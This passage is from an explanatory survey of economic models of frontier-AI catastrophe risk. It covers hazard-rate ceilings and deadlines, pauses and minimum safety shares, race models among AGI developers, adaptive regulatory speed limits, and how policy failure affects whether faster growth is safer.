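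Next comes the speed of learning. Gan assumes that half of usual learning needs no computing power of its own, since a developer learns something just by watching the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the computing power in safety research. Relative to usual effort, the speed of learning is

0.5 + 0.5 · √((1 − x)/0.05).

Full effort uses 20 times as much computing power as usual effort. The square root of 20 is 4.47, and half of that is 2.24, so learning is only 0.5 + 2.24 = 2.74 times as fast.

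| Safety effort, 1 − x | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard rate | Months to reach Q = 4.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 16.1 | 94 |
| 5% (usual) | 1 | 8.0 | 47 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 31 |
| 45% | 2 | 4.0 | 24 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 | 17.2 |

At full effort, Q grows by at most 0.086 · 2.74 = 0.236 a month. Development that respects the ceiling must therefore take at least

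4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

Changing the order of the research or pausing at a different time can't shorten this. The developer also can't get past the limit by spending more, because it has no computing power left to move.

If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the minimum time rises in inverse proportion. At half the productivity it is 34.4 months, longer than the 30 allowed. The two promises are compatible only if productivity is at least 57% (17.2/30) of the assumed value. The full-effort limit binds here because the regulator has promised more safety than anyone can produce in time, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the no-effort limit binds when safety isn't yet worth its cost.

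The same calculation works for other ceilings.

| Ceiling per month | Knowledge needed | Minimum months | Productivity needed for a 30-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.0492 | 4.05 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 23.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 33.7 | 1.12 |

Making the ceiling ten times as strict adds less than ten months. This seems optimistic, because it assumes that researchers can always find another way to halve the danger and that each halving takes no longer than the last. In Jones's 2025 calculation, spending can remove at most half of the risk. If the same limit applied here, the final model's hazard rate could never fall below 1.41 a month, and none of these ceilings could be met, however long researchers worked.

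The 17.2-month minimum also depends heavily on the square root. If the second half of learning rose in proportion to computing power, full effort would be 10.5 times as fast as usual effort and the minimum would be 4.5 months. If extra computing power didn't help at all, the minimum would be 47 months, and the promises would fail even at the assumed productivity. Gan chose the square root as an illustration, not from evidence about safety research.

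### Learning first, then repeating the full-speed path

The minimum time is too optimistic, because a developer that puts all its effort into safety for 17 months builds nothing new. Gan therefore looks for a policy under which the developer keeps both promises and also finishes development.

For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and holds capability constant. Waiting at this stage adds little risk because the first model's hazard rate is only about 0.002 a month. The developer then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

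Growing computing power makes the second phase easier. After a year the developer has four times as much, so it can do the capability research that used half of its original computing power, at the same speed, with 12.5 percent of the new total. It can put the other 87.5 percent into safety. Learning continues at 2.59 times the usual speed, almost as fast as under full effort.

Customers get nothing until month 30.

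During the second phase the developer also creates transition risk, which at full speed equals the state risk. The last step therefore has an unprotected hazard rate of 5.64 a month, and the knowledge needed rises from 4.05 to 4.74. At the assumed productivity, the two phases produce

0.086 · (12 · 2.74 + 18 · 2.59) = 6.8.

The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times its assumed value (4.74/6.8). Below 0.57 no policy works, and between 0.57 and 0.69 the question is open.

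Growth in computing power helps only modestly. If capability research still needed half of the total in the second phase, the same calculation would give a requirement of 0.78 instead of 0.69. Diminishing returns explain this too, since safety research with half of the computing power is already about three-quarters as fast as with all of it.

With productivity at 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent at full speed. The usual comparison with 75 percent understates the policy's effect because that figure assumes a higher productivity. At that higher productivity, the policy leaves a risk of 2 percent.

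Customers lose all the value of their services in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the total over five years. The five-year loss is small because models are much better by the end and computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes after month 30. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait until month 48 and lose 43 percent of the five-year total.

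A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed value could choose a version that takes less service away from customers. The developer would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, and the risk at the assumed productivity would be 8 percent.

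Both versions work only if knowledge from early models applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value by the last model, the original policy requires a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

### When delay adds risk

Whether a pause helps depends on when it starts. If the developer afterward continues along the same path, a month's pause lowers cumulative risk by about

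m · X − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, X is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the hazard rate while waiting. The table gives approximate values that follow from Gan's equations, with usual safety effort during the pause.

| Month when the pause starts | Risk still ahead, X | Risk removed by learning, m · X | Risk added by waiting, w | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
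| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous, and less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. Moving the capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause more than doubles the speed of learning, but it only delays the point at which a pause stops being useful to month 16.7.

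If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down steadily only adds danger, but a complete pause can still help. If the developer stops for a year at the start, its computing power quadruples during the pause, and it then passes through the dangerous levels faster. Waiting adds 0.03 to cumulative risk and the faster passage removes 0.20, so the chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points.

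That result relies on ζ = 1. If ζ is higher, the rush after the pause makes each step more dangerous and could cancel the benefit.

A strict ceiling can also increase total danger, because a low hazard rate adds up if it lasts long enough. A developer that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A regulator who cares about survival would do better to limit cumulative risk, although Gan notes that this promise would face the same problem with the deadline.

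### The pacing proposals in the model

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to slow development: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that developers use only older models for AI research, and a cap on risk. Gan adjusts each to cause a one-year delay and compares the results. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, under three assumptions about safety research. A minus sign means the chance rises.

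| Rule | Productivity as assumed | Productivity a quarter as high | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | 15 | 63 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 55 | 21 | 55 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12 | 6 | 13 |
| Older models for AI research | 7 | −12 | 19 |
| Cap on the hazard rate | 11 | −25 | 65 |

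The AI Futures Project considers the cap the best option if regulators can implement it well, but it is one of the weakest in Gan's main scenario. Gan's version lets development run at full speed until the hazard rate reaches the ceiling, after about 13 months, and then slows it. Most of the extra time therefore comes late, when waiting is dangerous.

The scenario also has an inconsistency. Gan works out how productive safety research is from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a cap would lower the risk to 40 percent. But when Gan simulates a cap with that productivity, the risk falls only to 64.5 percent.

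The two sides disagree about whether better models help with safety research. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late because it expects more capable AI to make the extra time more valuable. Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same at every stage. If the productivity of safety research triples over the period, the cap becomes the best rule in the table, though only slightly better than minimum shares.

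Minimum shares of computing power fix the dates of development but leave the risk unknown, while a cap on the hazard rate leaves the dates unknown. If safety research turns out to be half as productive as Gan assumes, development under the same cap takes 25 months longer instead of 12.

Safety effort doesn't have to delay development if all the computing power for it comes from customer services. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, taking computing power only from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during development. A regulator worried mainly about a rival might accept the higher remaining risk.

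### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Gan says that Anthropic's AI model Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under his direction, and that he checked the output. The minimum-time calculation is short enough to verify by hand, and it is correct, but the inputs are less certain.

The assumed productivity of safety research depends on treating the AI Futures Project's cap as a pause with only the usual safety effort. If the fall to 40 percent instead required the developer to move its capability-research computing power into safety during that year, safety research would be less than half as productive. The minimum time at the same ceiling would then rise from 17 months to more than 29. The promises would be barely compatible in theory, and learning first and then repeating the full-speed path would fail.

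Gan also reports that the requirements of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75. This holds only because the ceiling falls along with the risk. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the minimum time would be about 10.5 months and the required productivity about 0.35.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability research so that efforts to prevent risks can keep up. Gan's results suggest that a year could be very valuable if the developer spends it on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is much less hopeful and says that making the risk very small would take many years. Gan's model takes its productivity from an example by the AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes.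 That example covers only a possible fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent through regulation. Gan extends it to 8 or 2 percent by assuming that safety research keeps working at a predictable rate even when there is much more of it, and this extension is the least certain part of the result.

In the model, the developer obeys every rule and the regulator can observe the hazard rate each month. The foreign rival appears only as a deadline, and there are no competing developers at home. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds domestic competitors. A rival that keeps developing can reverse some of the conclusions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that a cap on the hazard rate and a rule requiring older models both lower the risk from the leading country's own AI but raise the risk for the world, because they slow development late and let the rival catch up when its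 models are already very capable.

Gan's main paper doesn't show that the two promises are worth keeping either, because it reports lost services and the chance of catastrophe separately and never weighs one against the other as Jones's planner does. The 13 percent loss of services also doesn't account for customers who don't survive and so get no services. If services stopped at the catastrophe, full speed would deliver only about a quarter of its five-year value on average, while learning first would deliver about 85 percent at the assumed productivity. On these numbers, even someone who cared only about AI services over the next five years would choose to wait, but not if they put the risk at full speed at 5 percent.

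## When safety effort is not set by a single planner

Faster growth can lower the total risk from existing technology even without any safety policy, if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough. Optimal policy strengthens the case for growth, but it requires someone to see the danger rising and pay to reduce it, and these decisions are split among many governments and companies with their own interests. A paper from the Australian Treasury (2026) gives two reasons to expect markets and governments to spend too little on preventing extinction. Safety is a global public good, so every country benefits no matter who pays, and many of the people who benefit haven't been born yet.

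### Policy on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own conclusion, in which protection improves on a fixed schedule regardless of how technology grows. The hazard rate is A · x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) is an index of safety policies and tools instead of a share of consumption. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Fast enough growth therefore makes catastrophe certain, because each technology arrives before the protection against it is ready.

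Suppose instead that x depends on technology rather than the date, with x = A^(−4). At k = 0.5, this policy gives the same hazard rate at every date as the fixed schedule. At any other speed, the two policies lead to very different results.

| k | Survival if x follows the calendar | Survival if x follows technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 37% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 45% |
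| 1.5 | 0 | 75% |

Someone who had only seen growth at k = 0.5 couldn't tell which column described the world, even with perfect data on past risk. The effect of an acceleration depends on why safety improved in the past, which a record of steady improvement doesn't reveal.

### Competing firms

In the counterexample, policy does not respond to technology. Competition can cause a different problem, in which developers see the danger but do too little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

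*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. A disaster would harm every firm, including those that lost the race.

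A made-up example shows how such a race can work. Let x be the share of its resources that a firm spends on speed. The firm reaches AGI at a rate of R · x per year, where R is the rate for a firm that spends everything on speed. Its AGI causes a disaster with probability p = 0.5 · x². The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 2 if there is one. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

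Let V be the value to a firm of being in the race. At the firm's best choice of x, the gain from slightly more speed equals its cost:

1 − 3p − V = 6p.

The left side is what the firm expects from reaching AGI itself, minus the value of the race that this would end. The right side is the cost of the added danger: going 1 percent faster makes a disaster 2 percent more likely, and a disaster costs the winner 3, counting the lost prize. Rearranging gives

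p = (1 − V)/9.

Firms are therefore more careful when they expect more from the race.

### When more resources make the race safer

If there are n identical firms, each one's expected payoff at the moment somebody reaches AGI is

(1 − p)/n − 2p.

Adding firms lowers each firm's chance of winning the prize but does not reduce its loss from a disaster. In this example, the payoff is positive with fewer than four firms, zero with four and negative with more.

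Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. If its arrival is good for the firms on average, getting it sooner raises V, and they take more care. If its arrival is bad for them, getting it sooner lowers V, and each firm becomes more eager to win the prize before another does. The table shows the effect of raising R from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster, R = 0.01 | Chance of disaster, R = 0.1 | Average wait for AGI |
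|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% | 9.2% | falls from 108 to 12 years |
| 4 | 11.1% | 11.1% | falls from 53 to 5 years |
| 10 | 11.9% | 12.8% | falls from 20 to 2 years |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of disaster, given that some firm reaches AGI, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below that value the firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose. In the example with two firms, multiplying the budget by ten lowers the share spent on speed only from 46 to 43 percent, so total speed still rises about ninefold.

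Firms may race toward AGI even when they expect it to be bad for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do it "because other firms are racing". A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With ten firms and R = 0.1, a firm that reaches AGI first expects a payoff of 0.62. But before anyone knows the winner, each firm expects AGI's arrival to lower its payoff by 0.17, so all ten would be better off if nobody built it.

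Greater wealth gives a single planner a reason to buy more safety, but it gives competing firms the same reason only if there are few enough of them.

### Which policies help

Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. In the example, a single firm with R = 0.2 takes about 15 years on average and has a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster. Splitting those resources equally between two firms shortens the average wait to 12 years and raises the risk to 9 percent. With ten firms, the wait is 10 years and the risk is 12 percent. Mergers could therefore improve welfare, although the example ignores the usual harm that monopolies do to customers.

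Limits on computing power or other resources are less reliable. With ten firms, cutting R from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the risk from 12.8 to 11.9 percent. With two firms, it raises the risk from 9.2 to 10.7 percent, although any disaster would come much later. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

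A firm can also commit to going more slowly. If its rivals believe the promise, they should slow down too, and everyone can gain. But a firm that commits to slowing down too much ends up worse off. In the example with two firms and R = 0.1, each spends 43 percent of its resources on speed. If one commits to 41 percent, both are better off. If it commits to 30 percent, its rival still spends 41 percent and gets most of the benefit, while the firm that made the commitment does worse than before. A binding rule for the whole industry avoids this problem. As Bueno de Mesquita points out, firms may support such rules because they reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

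The fourth policy is a government project that puts safety first. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Both benefits depend on the project staying cautious, because a government that started racing would be another competitor.

In other race models, too, shared danger may not restrain anyone, but the models differ on how the number of competitors matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region" where competition forces firms to deploy AGI as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies an activity that threatens everyone once it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the serious danger comes from having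 a second competitor, and competitors beyond the second make the players less reckless.

Polborn is also an author of the 2026 model, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. Basing merger policy on either model alone would be unwise. There is a stronger case for stopping a monopoly from turning into a race than for preferring three firms to six.

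### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator that wants to slow a dangerous technology usually knows less about it than the company developing it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what the regulator should do when it doesn't know how the company will learn about the danger or how much the company cares about harm to others.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn by doing, since using a technology on a larger scale reveals its effects, and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up can't be reversed. The company learns at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

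An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale that the technology may reach by each date. The company pays nothing if it stays below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

Suppose that society gains 1 from each unit of scale if the technology is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Society should then expand only if the chance that it is bad is below one-third. The company gains 1 or loses 0.5, so it wants to expand if that chance is below two-thirds. The regulator thinks the chance is 20 percent and allows expansion. If the company privately learns that the chance is 80 percent, it stops voluntarily, which is also best for society. If it learns that the chance is 50 percent, it expands even though stopping would be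 better for society, but a regulator in direct control would also have expanded.

The company's extra knowledge can therefore help society but can't leave it worse off than direct control would. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds for every way the company might learn and for all the preferences they allow. No other policy has a better worst case, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

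Some other policies offer the same guarantee, such as imposing the same cap but rewarding the company for expanding up to it. Once that policy was in force, though, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because without it the company might stop earlier if it learned bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace in this way. It therefore doesn't depend on the regulator being able to commit to keeping it.

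The result also holds if a bad technology can become good over time, for example through safety research, and this is harder at a larger scale. Slower progress then leaves more time for protection, as in the fixed-schedule example, as well as for learning.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the regulator's own information is. If the regulator is badly wrong about the danger, direct control would go badly, and the speed limit might do no better. The model also has only one company, and in it a bad technology lowers society's payoff without ending civilization. A national speed limit wouldn't bind a foreign rival, and Gan represents such a rival as a deadline. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

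### How bad policy has to be

Policy failure can thus justify slower progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, citing Shulman and Thornley's argument that existing policy is far from optimal even by the standards of people who discount the future at ordinary rates. But they argue that slowing progress reduces cumulative risk only if the failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that growth would eventually bring.

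Some severe failures don't meet this test. In the state-risk simulation, policymakers who give the future only a tenth of its proper value start spending on safety about 75 years too late, and the hazard rate eventually runs at about six times its optimal level. The probability of surviving forever falls from 65 to about 12 percent. Yet these policymakers still do more for safety as technology advances, so faster growth still helps. Doubling the growth rate from today onward, with the same safety effort at each technology level, would raise the chance of survival from 12 to about 34 percent, compared with a rise from 65 to 81 percent under optimal policy. Faster growth helps more under this kind of bad policy because there is more danger to get through.

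In another variation on the simulation, society makes no safety effort until a fixed year, perhaps because governments need that long to reach a treaty, and then follows the optimal policy. The table shows the probability of surviving forever for three growth rates during the wait, with growth of 2 percent a year afterward.

| Years until policy starts | 1% growth | 2% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
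| 20 | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| 50 | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| 75 | 61% | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 58% | 53% | 20% |

If the treaty takes 20 years, faster growth is still safer. At 50 years the growth rate hardly matters, and at 100 years rapid growth is disastrous. The optimal policy in this simulation starts in year 25 at 2 percent growth, so a treaty that arrived 25 years late, in year 50, would cancel the benefit of acceleration. That would be a long failure to act, but not an unusual one for an international agreement. The slower path gains much less than the faster path loses, so in this simulation uncertainty about the treaty's date is a stronger reason to avoid speeding up growth than to slow it down.

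Policy may also respond to growth too weakly. Suppose that society lowers the consumption share, x, by m percent whenever technology advances by 1 percent. The hazard rate then changes by α − βm percent, so with the simulation's values it falls only if m is above 0.5. The planner's long-run value of m is 0.6, which makes survival possible. At m = 0.5, the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Yet the two policies would be hard to tell apart in any one decade. Even after technology has advanced 400-fold, a society that started with x = 1 would consume about 3 percent of its potential at m = 0.6 and 5 percent at m = 0.5.

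With such a weak response, slower growth could only postpone a catastrophe, because the danger from existing technology would still add up without limit. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when the weak response is temporary and better policy depends on time rather than wealth, as when governments are negotiating a treaty or researchers need years to finish safety work. If governments act only once citizens are rich enough to demand safety, slower growth would delay the policy too.
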